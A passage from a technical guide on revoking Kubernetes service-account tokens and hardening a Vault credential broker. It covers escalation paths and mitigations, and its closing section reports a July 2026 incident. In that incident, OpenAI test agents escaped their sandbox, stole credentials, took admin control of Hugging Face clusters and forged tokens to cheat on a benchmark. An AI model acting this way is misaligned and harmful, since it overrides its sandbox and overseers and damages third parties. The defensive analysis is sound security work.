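| API server, lingering pod with the usual 30-second shutdown | About 100 seconds |
| Kubelet, which calls TokenReview and caches the result | About 2 minutes more |
| A service that checks tokens offline | Until the token expires |

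The kubelet's figure is a default that an administrator can lower. Other services that call TokenReview may also cache results, for however long their developers chose. Removing a role binding avoids these authentication caches because the API server checks RBAC on each request. The removal usually takes effect within a second.

Deleting objects in the cluster does not stop an offline verifier from accepting a token. The only way to force revocation is to replace the cluster's signing key and withdraw the old public key. This invalidates every token signed with the old key, including those that running pods depend on, and offline verifiers keep accepting the old tokens until they next download the keys. Replacing the key is appropriate when the signing key has been stolen, but it is far too disruptive for one leaked agent token.

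### How long a leaked token stays useful

After a leak, the token works until it expires or until somebody has noticed the leak, deleted the right object and waited for the server to react:

```
exposure = min(remaining lifetime,
               detection + deletion + server delay)
```

These estimates assume the worst case, in which the token leaks right after it is issued and its remaining lifetime equals the TTL. They also allow one minute for the server delay. In the table, an alert takes three minutes to reach an engineer, who needs five to find and delete the service account. The slower cases allow nine minutes for the deletion.

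| How the team learns of the leak | TTL 10 minutes | TTL 1 hour | TTL 768 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert after 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| An engineer notices after 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Someone reads the transcript after 15 hours | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 15 hours 10 minutes |
| Nobody notices | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 768 hours |

With a ten-minute token, even the fast response saves only one minute, so operators can let the token expire and focus on preventing the next one from being issued. With a one-hour token, revocation is worth the effort if detection takes minutes. With a 768-hour token, the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly the leak is detected. GitGuardian found years-old leaked credentials that still worked, which is a bad sign for quick detection.

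The last row also applies to a team that uses existing-account mode and relies on `vault lease revoke`. Even if the alert arrives after three minutes and the engineer acts at once, the deletion never happens, so the exposure lasts for the token's remaining lifetime.

Most leaks happen later in the token's life. If a leak is equally likely at any moment, the average remaining lifetime is half the TTL, or ten minutes for the agent in "shop". A token copied into a transcript will have expired by the time someone reads it the next day.

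The formula covers one token, but an attacker on the agent's host also receives each replacement, which has its own full lifetime. If the engineer cuts off the agent's access to Vault after 40 minutes and does nothing in the cluster, a ten-minute token issued just before the cutoff works until it expires, so the attacker has access for 50 minutes in total.

Nine minutes is also more than enough time for a script to download the current logs of every pod in "shop", which takes a few seconds. Even in the best row of the table, the thief has time to finish reading them. Fast revocation helps more against an attacker who needs time, such as one still working out what the token permits.

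### When revocation fails

`vault lease revoke` normally returns before Vault has deleted anything. Its message, "All revocation operations queued successfully!", means only that the revocations were queued. During an incident, an engineer needs the `-sync` option, which makes the command wait for the result and report any error.

Vault fails to delete the account if it can't reach the cluster, its own credential has expired, or someone has removed its permission to delete service accounts. It retries at growing intervals, and after six failures it marks the lease "irrevocable" and leaves it to an operator, who can list such leases through the `sys/leases` endpoint. Meanwhile the token keeps working until it expires, and a thief who can reach the API server can use it even when Vault can't connect to the cluster.

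The `-force` option removes a stuck lease from Vault's records even if the clean-up in the cluster has failed. An operator should delete the account by hand before using `-force`, because Vault has no record of the account afterwards.

If Vault itself is down, the engineer can still revoke access with `kubectl`, as long as someone other than Vault has permission to delete service accounts in "shop". It is worth checking this before an incident. It also helps to make the broker's objects easy to find. *KubernetesWriteRoleRequest.md*, a page from the documentation of an OpenBao client library, lists a field named `extra_labels` that puts chosen labels on every object the broker generates. With a label such as `issued-by=vault`, one command finds them all:

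```
kubectl -n shop get serviceaccounts,roles,rolebindings \
  -l issued-by=vault --sort-by=.metadata.creationTimestamp
```

Accounts older than the longest permitted lease are left over from failed clean-ups. Their tokens have expired, but the accounts still have their permissions, and anyone allowed to create pods or tokens in the "shop" namespace can use those permissions.

Leftover accounts and bindings can also exist without a lease, because Vault may crash after creating them but before returning a token. Vault plugins record this unfinished work and roll it back later. HashiCorp's *Vault Plugin* (2024) lists a minimum age of ten minutes for these records in the Kubernetes plugin, so an account that stays in the list for 15 minutes after a crash is not a concern.

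When the API server is down, nobody can delete objects to revoke a stolen token. The token can't be used against the API server either, but services that check tokens offline still accept it.

### Connections that stay open

The API server authenticates a request when it arrives and doesn't check the token again, even if the request stays open for a long time. The agent's Role allows it to open two kinds of long-running request. It can watch pods and events, and it can follow a pod's log as it grows, because "get" on `pods/log` includes following.

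Suppose the thief began following the payment pod's log at 9:05. The engineer deletes the service account at 9:11, and every new request then gets a 401. The stream that is already open keeps delivering payment logs until the pod stops or the connection breaks, which could be hours later. The exposure formula doesn't include this extra time, and a shorter TTL doesn't reduce it.

By default, the API server closes a watch after a random time between 30 and 60 minutes, although a client can ask for longer. A shell opened through `pods/exec` can stay open indefinitely while someone uses it, because it usually closes only after four hours without traffic. This is another reason to leave `pods/exec` out of an agent's role.

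Deleting the agent's pod closes the connections the agent opened, but not a connection from a thief's laptop. The engineer can end that connection by restarting the payment pod, whose log the thief is following, dropping the connection at the firewall, or restarting the API servers one after another. Restarting the payment pod is quickest and interrupts only one service. To find streams that may be open, the engineer can search the audit log for requests with the token's `jti` that have a start entry but no completion entry.

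### Effects that outlast the token

After the engineer has ended the token and its connections, the cluster still contains whatever the token was used to change. The `jti` makes those changes easy to list:

```
jq -c 'select(
    .user.extra["authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id"][0]
      == "JTI=5b0f6c1e-93a7-4d52-8c1b-2f7e60a4d918"
    and (.verb | IN("create", "update", "patch", "delete",
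                    "deletecollection")))
  | [.requestReceivedTimestamp, .verb, .requestURI,
     .responseStatus.code]' audit.log
```

**Changed Deployments.** If no admission policy limits the agent to restarts, a thief could have replaced the container image of "web" at 9:07. Kubernetes keeps running the new image after the revocation and starts it again whenever a pod fails. A rolling update already in progress also continues, because the Deployment controller carries it out under its own identity. `kubectl rollout undo` restores an earlier pod template but not the replica count or other settings, so the team should reapply its own configuration files.

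The same patch could have made the "web" pods run as the store's release account. The kubelet would then give those pods tokens for that account and renew them as long as the pods exist, even if "web-investigator" is deleted. Tracing such a token by its `jti` would also be harder, because the audit log would show that a node requested it. The engineer would have to go from the pod to its Deployment and look for whoever last patched it.

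Revoking a token does not take back data the thief has already read. If the payment log contained customers' addresses, the company has a data breach to deal with, and if it contained a database password, someone has to change that password.

The agent in "shop" can't request tokens. An agent with permission to create "serviceaccounts/token" could have obtained one for another account, with a lifetime limited only by the cluster's maximum, and revoking the first token wouldn't revoke the new one. The audit log records the new token's identifier for each TokenRequest made with the stolen token, so the engineer can trace the tokens requested with it, and any requested with those in turn. A client certificate would be worse, since Kubernetes can't revoke one.

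With the restart-only policy in place, most of this list would not apply. The thief could still have restarted "web" and copied logs, but the engineer would have no altered Deployment to repair.

### When revocation is complete

It is hard to know when to stop looking for work that a revoked agent has left behind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a precise test. It starts from an agent that leaves a message in a queue for another program to act on later. The controller successfully cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but the queued message still causes a payment or a deletion an hour later.

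Zhu and Wang call the state they want "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The "root" is the original grant of authority, here the permission to investigate "web", and has nothing to do with the broker's root credential. In simplified form, revocation of a grant is complete when these conditions hold:

1. The issuer creates no further authority from the grant. Zhu and Wang call this moment the cut.
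2. Every system that can carry out a protected action has installed a barrier, or fence, and rejects actions under the old grant from then on.
3. Every relevant action accepted before a fence has a receipt, and it can't lead to further actions.
4. Every message or task on its way between systems has reached a recorded end.
5. Any work that continues has a separate, current authorization that doesn't depend on the old grant.

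A verifier then returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" means that something is known to be still open, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing. Waiting or retrying does not by itself turn an indeterminate verdict into success. This rule is useful because operators can easily mistake missing evidence for success.

The fifth condition guards against revoking too much. Deleting the shared account "web-investigator" disables the stolen token but also stops a second, legitimate investigation. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, that investigation could continue once the system had reauthorized the same remaining work under the investigation's own grant.

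The paper proves that the verifier never wrongly reports completion, provided that nine assumptions hold. The most demanding is a list of every system and channel the agent's authority can reach. The paper also argues that no method can give a reliable answer for a system that neither reports its pending work nor accepts a fence, because such a system looks the same from outside whether or not an action is still pending.

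Zhu and Wang tested the protocol by writing a program that records grants, cuts and fences in a local file, then running 17 cases with outcomes specified beforehand. In the central comparison, a separate process had already scheduled an action when the controller intervened. The process acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the action anyway.

| Intervention | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
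| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Rejected |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| Cut and fence, with a process holding old data | 1 | Rejected |

All 17 cases ended as specified. A second program, written separately to check the records, gave the same result for every case. It also rejected 44 records that had been altered and given new checksums to match.

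These results show that the program does what its design requires, but not how often revocation fails in real systems, because the actions were inert entries in a file and no outside service took part. Zhu and Wang also did not test ordinary token revocation and only analysed its gaps theoretically. Nobody has yet connected the protocol to Vault or Kubernetes, and Zhu and Wang don't claim that it would work there unchanged. The definition is the more useful part for now, since an operator can apply it by hand.

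In the "shop" namespace, revocation begins when Vault stops issuing tokens to the agent. Deleting the service account then causes the API server to reject the agent's existing tokens, normally within about ten seconds. Any open log streams also have to end. The audit log provides partial confirmation that the agent's activity has stopped, but it can't confirm that a Deployment the agent changed will have no further effects.

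The metrics service checks tokens offline, so it can't block an individual token. In such a case, Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence if the clocks are reliable and nothing derived from the token remains. For the agent's twenty-minute token, the engineer can close the incident at that service at 9:20. With a 768-hour token issued at the same time, the incident would stay open until 8 November.

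## The root credential that the broker holds

The agent's token expires at 9:20, but the credential that Vault used to request it keeps working. Vault needs this root credential for every token it issues in the cluster, so nobody can retire it after one investigation. Anyone who copies it can send TokenRequests directly to the API server, bypassing Vault's login checks, policies and broker roles.

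### What each mode needs

By default, a Vault server that runs in the cluster uses the service account of its own pod. How much that account must be able to do depends on the mode:

| Mode | What Vault's own service account must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Existing account | Create tokens |
| New account | Also create and delete service accounts and role bindings, and hand out an existing Kubernetes role |
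| Generated role | Also create and delete Kubernetes roles, including ones with permissions Vault lacks |

HashiCorp publishes a "minimal" ClusterRole for the first row and a "full" one for all three rows. The middle row follows from Kubernetes' rule that a caller can bind a role only if it has the role's permissions or the "bind" verb.

HashiCorp's example for the new-account mode satisfies that rule by also binding the agent's role to Vault's account. Vault could then restart "web" in "shop" itself, under the username `system:serviceaccount:vault:vault`. The restart-only admission policy doesn't cover that username, so Vault could also change the container image. It is better to grant Vault "bind" on the single role "web-investigator". A thief with the root credential could still bind that role to another account, but the audit log would show the new binding.

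Infisical uses the same method as HashiCorp for its dynamic type, and notes that an account must be able to read Secrets itself to create temporary accounts that can read them.

HashiCorp warns that finding the right permissions for Vault will probably take some trial and error. An administrator who gets repeated 403 errors may well copy the full ClusterRole instead of working out a narrower one.

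### Why the "minimal" role is enough to take over a cluster

The minimal ClusterRole for Vault has one rule, which allows `create` on `serviceaccounts/token`. The rule lists no account names, and HashiCorp attaches the role with a ClusterRoleBinding, so Vault can create tokens for every service account in every namespace. Vault can therefore do anything that the most powerful service account in the cluster can do.

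That account is usually very powerful. Kubernetes documents that the control plane can run each of its built-in controllers under a separate service account. One of them, "clusterrole-aggregation-controller", has the "escalate" verb so that it can assemble combined ClusterRoles such as "edit". An attacker with Vault's credential could request a token for that controller and use it to add every permission to Vault's own "minimal" ClusterRole. Those two requests would make Vault's account a cluster administrator. On a cluster without this controller account, the attacker could instead request a token for an add-on that has administrator rights.

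ARMO's *C-0282*, a check based on the Center for Internet Security's Kubernetes benchmark, recommends removing permission to create service-account tokens wherever possible, because someone who has it cluster-wide can issue long-lived tokens and keep access after losing their own account. ARMO rates the problem as medium severity, which seems too low for a grant that isn't limited to named service accounts.

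The full ClusterRole makes the takeover simpler because it grants "bind" and "escalate" on all roles and ClusterRoles, so Vault can attach the built-in "cluster-admin" role to itself in one request. HashiCorp writes that Vault's account is "essentially a cluster administrator account", especially with broader permissions, and OpenBao repeats both ClusterRoles and the warning. The warning applies almost equally to the minimal role, with which the takeover requires only one more request.

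### More power for the broker, easier revocation

An administrator can reduce all of these permissions by granting them only in "shop". Even then, the modes that make a token easy to revoke give the broker more power:

| How the broker issues tokens | How it ends one early | What a thief gains with the root credential |
|---|---|---|
| For one existing account | It can't, so an engineer has to delete the account | The agent's permissions |
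| For one existing account, bound to a Secret | It deletes the Secret | Possibly every service account in "shop" |
| For a new account | It deletes the account | Every service account in "shop" |
| For a new account with a generated role | It deletes the account | Every permission that can exist in "shop" |

The third row involves broader access than necessary because an RBAC rule can list only exact names, and the new accounts have random ones. Vault therefore needs permission to create tokens for every account in "shop", including the release account, which can change every Deployment there.

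Using Secret-bound tokens could let a thief with the root credential obtain a permanent token for the release account. The broker needs only two additional permissions for Secret-bound tokens, to create and to delete Secrets, but permission to create Secrets also covers the type that, according to the Kubernetes documentation, holds a permanent service-account token.

Withholding "get" on Secrets is only a partial defence. The response to the create request doesn't contain the token, because the control plane adds it afterwards. But a pod in "shop" can mount the Secret, and if the Secret has a finalizer, the API server returns the whole object when asked to delete it. Permission to delete is also risky because it covers the store's real passwords as well as the empty Secrets.

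Moving "web-investigator" to a separate namespace, "shop-agents", that holds no other powerful accounts and no passwords solves most of this. The agent keeps the same permissions, because a role binding in "shop" can refer to an account in another namespace. The broker then creates tokens and Secrets only in "shop-agents", and an admission policy can reject any Secret it creates that isn't of the ordinary type "Opaque". The restart-only policy must be updated with the account's new username.

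With both measures, Secret-bound tokens belong between the other options, though a team still has to write its own broker. Vault's new-account mode can't use the separate namespace because Vault creates the account and its binding in the same namespace.

### When someone steals the root credential

If Vault runs in the cluster, the root credential is a file in Vault's pod. An attacker can copy it by running a command in that pod or taking over its node. Anyone who can create pods in Vault's namespace can also get the credential by starting a new pod under Vault's service account. Kubernetes advises running pods with powerful accounts on few nodes and away from publicly exposed pods. For Vault, this means running on separate nodes, in a namespace where nobody else can create pods.

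Deleting Vault's pod invalidates the stolen copy of its credential, but not the tokens the thief has already issued. Their lifetime is limited only by the cluster's maximum, and `vault lease revoke` can't revoke them because they aren't among Vault's leases.

An engineer has to compare every TokenRequest made under Vault's username in the audit log with Vault's own records, then delete and re-create the service account for each token without a matching lease. If the audit log has a gap, the only safe course is to replace the cluster's signing key, despite the disruption.

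### When the broker's software has a flaw

Cyata, a security company that works on identities for AI agents, found the best-known recent flaws in Vault. Its *Vault Fault*, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, lists nine flaws in Vault and five in a competing product, CyberArk Conjur. The two worst in Vault could let an attacker run code on Vault's server or gain root privileges within Vault. Computer Weekly reported that the code execution flaw was the only remote one of its kind found in Vault's ten years, and that it had apparently been exploitable for almost as long.

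Cyata writes that attackers could take over a vault "in some cases without any valid credentials", but its statement covers both products. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-22* (2025) describes the two worst Vault flaws as exploitable by operators who already have high privileges. That makes them less alarming, though an attacker could first have used one of the login flaws on the same list. HashiCorp fixed eight of the issues in Vault 1.20.2 and in updates to three older release lines. It judged the ninth a low risk and published advice on limiting it until a fix was ready.

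OpenBao began in late 2023 as a fork of Vault's code, so its users have to follow HashiCorp's advisories as well as OpenBao's.

Three of HashiCorp's April 2026 bulletins describe further flaws in Vault. *HCSEC-2026-07* (2026) describes a configuration in which Vault passed a caller's Vault token to a login plugin. *HCSEC-2026-05* (2026) covers a flaw that let some users delete secrets without permission. According to *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026), someone without a login could prevent operators from generating a new root token or replacing Vault's keys. Vault 2.0.0 fixes all three flaws.

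HashiCorp has also had to address code execution on the Vault server more than once. Its bulletin *HCSEC-2026-16* (2026), published in July, reports that Vault didn't consistently protect its plugin directory, and lists 2.0.1, 1.21.6 and 1.20.11 among the fixed versions. Another bulletin, published on 7 October, covers code execution through plugin entries restored from a backup snapshot.

An attacker who can run code on Vault's server can read the root credential and everything else Vault stores. Cyata's claim that "your infrastructure is already lost" if the vault is compromised is too strong for a cluster where Vault's account has few permissions. In "shop", the loss could be limited to some logs and one Deployment. But many companies also keep database passwords in Vault, and the attacker would get those too.

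### When the broker's policy is too wide

A broker without software flaws still issues whatever its configuration allows. A broker role that permits every namespace is one example. A less obvious one is a Vault policy that covers `kubernetes/*`, perhaps because someone wanted to save typing. The agent then has access to three kinds of path:

| Path | What an agent could do with write access |
|---|---|
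| `kubernetes/creds/...` | Request tokens through any broker role |
| `kubernetes/roles/...` | Write a new broker role for any account or namespace |
| `kubernetes/config` | Change how Vault connects to the cluster |

The second row gives the agent everything that Vault's account can do in the cluster. The third may give it the root credential itself. Vault and OpenBao both omit credentials when someone reads this configuration. But anyone who can change the API server's address in the configuration can point Vault at their own server, and Vault would then send the root credential there with its next request.

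An agent's policy should therefore allow one exact path. Some teams instead allow a broad path and exclude parts of it with "deny" rules, which are available in Vault but not in RBAC. Allowing only the exact path avoids relying on these rules, and another of HashiCorp's bulletins from 7 October concerns a way around them.

Vault's own Role in the cluster also limits which accounts it can create tokens for. If a broker role permits every namespace but Vault's account can create tokens only for "web-investigator", a request for any other account fails with a 403.

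### When the broker serves the wrong caller

A broker can also follow its rules and still be misled about whom it is serving. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with many permissions uses them for someone who has few.

Two flaws from 2026 show how this happens in tools used with Vault. The Vault Secrets Operator, which users configure through Kubernetes objects, copies secrets from Vault into a cluster. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-28* (2026) reports that a user with limited permissions could make the operator read files from its own pod and send them to an address of the user's choice. Version 1.5.0 fixes the flaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54725* describes a similar flaw in vault-secrets-webhook, which inserts secrets into pods. An annotation could make the webhook send a service-account token to an attacker's server. This flaw has a severity score of 9.6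 out of 10, and version 1.23.1 fixes it.

Neither flaw is in the engine that issues tokens, but both programs run close to Vault and hold credentials. In October 2025, HashiCorp announced a related flaw in Vault's login method for AWS, which let callers bypass authentication because Vault mishandled its cache.

With agents, this can happen without any flaw. Suppose several employees use the agent through a chat channel, and one of them has no access to "shop". She asks the agent to summarize the payment pod's log. The agent logs in to Vault under its own identity, Vault issues the token, and she reads a log that the API server would have denied her. Vault can't prevent this, because the login identifies only the pod. The agent's code has to check each user's permissions before it requests a credential, or the team has to limit the channel to people who may see everything the agent can see.

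### A broker outside the cluster

When Vault runs outside the cluster, no kubelet supplies it with fresh tokens, so an administrator has to store one in the `service_account_jwt` field of Vault's configuration. If this token expires, Vault can't issue new service-account tokens, so the easiest choice is a token that never expires.

Infisical's instructions for its "Token" method tell the administrator to create a Secret with a permanent service-account token and paste the token into Infisical. The company wanted to remove a permanent token from its agent, but now has one in the broker. With the ClusterRole from Infisical's instructions, this token can create tokens for any service account in the cluster, while the agent's old token could only restart one Deployment.

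Moving the token to a broker can still improve security, because a broker is usually better guarded than a laptop and doesn't read logs that may contain hostile instructions. But the original Secret must stay in the cluster, since deleting it would invalidate the token. Infisical's example puts the Secret in the "default" namespace, where anyone with permission to read Secrets can copy the token.

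There are several ways to avoid storing a permanent token:

- **A helper inside the cluster.** Infisical offers a Gateway, a program that runs in a pod and uses that pod's service account. No cluster token leaves the cluster. An attacker who controls Infisical can still send requests through the Gateway, but only until someone shuts it down.
- **A scheduled replacement.** A small job in the cluster can write a fresh one-hour token to Vault's configuration every half hour. A stolen copy then expires soon. The job needs write access to `kubernetes/config`, so it needs as much protection as Vault.
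- **Self-renewal.** Vault's account could have permission to request tokens for itself, and a script could use it. This is the weakest option because a thief with one valid token can renew it in the same way.

### A smaller Role for Vault in "shop"

Most of the danger disappears if Vault can create tokens only for "web-investigator". RBAC can't normally restrict "create" by name, but it can for subresources, because the name of the parent object is already in the request. This Role uses that exception:

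```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: vault-token-issuer
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["serviceaccounts/token"]
  resourceNames: ["web-investigator"]
  verbs: ["create"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: vault-token-issuer
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
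  kind: Role
  name: vault-token-issuer
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: vault
  namespace: vault
```

Vault also has to check the agent's login token with a TokenReview call. The built-in ClusterRole `system:auth-delegator` allows this without letting Vault change anything in the cluster.

The new Role restricts nothing until the administrator removes the ClusterRoleBinding from HashiCorp's example, because permissions only add up. Two commands check the result:

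```
kubectl auth can-i create serviceaccounts/web-investigator \
  --subresource=token -n shop \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:vault:vault

kubectl auth can-i create \
  serviceaccounts/clusterrole-aggregation-controller \
  --subresource=token -n kube-system \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:vault:vault
```

The first should print "yes" and the second "no".

A company with twenty shops can write the same rule as a ClusterRole and bind it separately in each namespace. Each new type of agent then needs a change to Vault's permissions in the cluster. This is extra work, but it prevents anyone from adding a new type of agent by changing Vault alone.

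With this Role, a thief who has the root credential can do what the agent can do in "shop" and no more. The thief can still choose the token's lifetime and audience, because RBAC doesn't check either. An admission policy can:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: vault-token-limits
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
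    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["serviceaccounts/token"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-vault
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:vault:vault'
  validations:
  - message: "Vault may issue tokens for at most one hour."
    expression: "object.spec.expirationSeconds <= 3600"
  - message: "Vault may issue tokens only for the API server."
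    expression: >-
      object.spec.audiences.all(a,
        a == 'https://kubernetes.default.svc.cluster.local')
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: vault-token-limits
spec:
  policyName: vault-token-limits
  validationActions: ["Deny", "Audit"]
```

If Vault also issues tokens for the metrics service, the administrator adds that audience. For the new-account mode, another condition could require `request.name` to start with "web-investigator-", a prefix rule that RBAC can't express.

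The policy works only because Vault's account has limited permissions. If the account had HashiCorp's full ClusterRole, someone who stole its credential could create a second account, make it an administrator and use it to delete the policy.

### Other ways to protect the root credential

The transitional one-year extension also applies to the token that Kubernetes mounts into Vault's pod, and Vault's pods tend to run for a long time. An administrator can avoid the extension by switching it off or by mounting a token with a lifetime other than the standard 3,607 seconds. Vault must then reread the token file each time the token is replaced, which is worth testing. An attacker who stays in the pod can still read each new token.

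A company that manages ten clusters from one Vault should give Vault a different credential for each, so that a stolen credential gives access to only one cluster. A shared broker credential played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Separate credentials don't help if an attacker takes over Vault, because it holds all ten. To limit the damage in that case, the production clusters need their own Vault.

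With an external signer, the private key that signs the cluster's service-account tokens can stay in a hardware module that signs on request and never releases the key. An attacker who controls the API server can still get tokens signed, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. This protects the signing key, which sits above Vault's credential, but doesn't help if someone steals Vault's credential itself.

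**Alerts that don't depend on Vault.** The API server logs every TokenRequest, including those that bypass Vault. With the smaller Role in place, Vault has no reason to ask for any account except "web-investigator", so this search should find nothing:

```
jq -c 'select(
    .user.username == "system:serviceaccount:vault:vault"
    and .verb == "create"
    and .objectRef.subresource == "token"
    and (.objectRef.namespace != "shop"
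         or .objectRef.name != "web-investigator"))' audit.log
```

A careful thief would request only tokens for "web-investigator". A team can detect this by comparing the number of tokens the cluster issued under Vault's credential with the number of leases Vault recorded. If the cluster issued 53 tokens in a day and Vault recorded 50 leases, three tokens need an explanation. A request from an address that isn't Vault's is another clear sign of theft.

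Ready-made alerts need adjusting for a broker. Elastic's *Kubernetes Creation of a RoleBinding Referencing a ServiceAccount* flags new role bindings, and Elastic advises analysts to look for token requests around the same time. In the new-account mode, Vault creates a binding for every investigation, so this alert would fire fifty times a day. It is better to exclude only bindings that attach the expected role to an account with the expected prefix. Excluding Vault's username would also hide bindings created by a thief who uses Vault's credential.

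Alerts come after the token exists, so they can only shorten the time a thief has to use it, provided the logs go to a system that Vault's administrators can't alter.

### Whether the broker is worth the risk

A broker gives a company one place to control its agents' access. Without one, twenty agents in twenty namespaces might each have a permanent token, stored on laptops, build servers and vendors' platforms. To cut off all the agents, an engineer has to find every service account. With a broker, one change to the login method stops new tokens for all twenty, and Vault's log shows which agent made each request.

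The argument against using a broker is that it becomes a target worth attacking. A stolen permanent token gives access to one namespace, while a stolen root credential gives access to all twenty, even when it is restricted to the agents' accounts. With HashiCorp's minimal ClusterRole, it gives access to the whole cluster. A broker outage also affects every agent at once, possibly during the incident they are supposed to investigate.

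*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes concentrating authority even further, so that only the broker has permission to change production. The broker makes a change after checking a signed certificate for that specific action, which would stop a manipulated agent from using its token for something else. But the paper's security argument assumes that nobody can tamper with the broker or steal its signing key, so it doesn't cover a broker that an attacker has taken over. The prototype also reportedly uses 60-second Kubernetes tokens, which the standard TokenRequest call would reject as too short, so the Kubernetes part of the results needs confirmation.

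A broker reduces the harm from leaked agent tokens but increases the harm from the rare theft of its root credential. Agent tokens are more likely to leak because they pass through programs that read untrusted text and save transcripts. A broker is therefore worth using if its root credential can grant only the permissions the agents already have. A company with a single agent and HashiCorp's sample ClusterRole would be safer with a permanent token that could only read logs in "shop" and restart "web".

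The agent in "shop" might not need a broker. If each investigation runs as a Job in that namespace under "web-investigator", the pod's own bound token is enough. A broker is useful when the agent runs outside the cluster or also needs credentials for databases and other clusters.

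## What the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion showed

In July 2026, AI agents stole a broker's credential at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to several of its Kubernetes clusters. The main source is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), which includes the configuration mistakes the company found in its own systems.

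### Who ran the agents and what they wanted

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI writes in its technical report that an internal research model carried out much of the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The company had disabled certain safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities. It didn't intend the attack, and no person directed the individual steps.

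Both companies regard the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, ExploitGym. The agents broke out of OpenAI's isolated environment through an unknown flaw in the software that delivered packages to it. They then took over a code-testing service on another provider's platform and used it as a base. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. Two flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets let them read files in a production pod and later run their own code in one.

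The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Hugging Face first described these as the test's solutions, then revised its text to say more cautiously that the names and files "suggest a connection" to the test. Schneier (2026) reproduces the revised wording in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, and Dubach points out the edit in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The edit weakens the claim that the agents found what they were looking for, but not the account of how they got in.

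### From one pod to several clusters

Most of the damage happened on Saturday, 11 July. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), at 10:10 UTC the agents read the service-account token that Kubernetes had mounted into the dataset pod. From the pod, they could also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies each machine with temporary credentials. Those credentials let them authenticate to the API server as the node.

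Using the node's identity, the agents called TokenRequest to get tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, the software that connects pods to their disks. Kubernetes allows a node to request tokens for the pods it runs, so the agents didn't need to exploit another flaw for this step. The tokens reportedly lasted 24 hours. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a trackr.live post, attributes that lifetime to what the API server allowed. AI models drafted the post and a person reviewed it, but its account of these steps agrees with Delinea's.

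The storage driver's ClusterRole allowed it to create pods in every namespace, and no admission policy rejected privileged pods. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents started a privileged pod at 19:53 and took control of its node. They then spread to eleven nodes using software that restarted itself, so deleting their pods would not have removed them.

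Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's Secrets, including one that held 136 keys. Among them were a key for the company's private network and the credential of an access broker. Hugging Face traces everything the agents did afterwards to this one read.

**The broker's credential.** The broker was an internal service that other systems used to reach several clusters. It seems to have passed on connections rather than issuing tokens as Vault does in "shop", but its credential was just as valuable as Vault's root credential. Every cluster behind the broker accepted the same credential and placed its holder in `system:masters`, a group whose members bypass RBAC. The agents used it at 22:43 and became administrators of two clusters within one second. They later reached most of the clusters that accepted it. Hugging Face wrote that it "had wrongly provisioned that broker".

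SecureLayer7, another security company, puts the time from running code in one pod to administering several clusters at about thirteen hours.

### The stolen signing key

The Secrets also contained a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so the agents could forge these tokens instead of stealing or requesting them. The forged tokens gave access to datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, so the key was apparently separate from the one Kubernetes uses to sign service-account tokens.

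Observers saw the forged tokens used only to read private datasets that the agents had created. The potential harm was greater, though trackr.live points out that a valid signature doesn't guarantee access everywhere, since a service may also check the token's audience and apply its own permissions. The audience check offers little protection here because anyone with the key can write in the audience a service expects.

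An attacker who takes over the program that issues tokens can get forged tokens signed, even if a hardware module holds the key. trackr.live therefore recommends putting a small service in front of the key to check each token's subject, audience and lifetime before signing.

### What each control would have changed

In the table, "HF" marks settings that Hugging Face identified as mistakes. The other entries, and the exact effect of every control, are inferences from how Kubernetes works.

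| Step | Shorter TTL | Narrower role | Revocation | Admission policy | Separate broker credential for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting the storage driver's tokens | Little, because the node could request more | The tokens would have allowed less | Little while the agents could act as the node | Could have capped the lifetime | No effect |
| Creating a privileged pod | Little, because one request was enough | Would have prevented it (HF) | Too late once the pod was running | Would have prevented it, if exceptions were narrow (HF) | No effect |
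| Reading the 136 keys | Copies would have expired sooner, if the keys themselves had a TTL | Fewer keys within reach | Would have required replacing every key | No effect on reads | The copied broker credential would have opened one cluster |
| Using the broker's credential | The agents might have needed a fresh copy | Less control over each cluster (HF) | Would have ended access if someone had noticed in time | Little, because an administrator can delete the policy | Access to one cluster instead of many (HF) |
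| Signing identity tokens | Little, because the agents could sign new ones | Might have kept the key out of reach | Works once every service drops the old public key | No effect | No effect |

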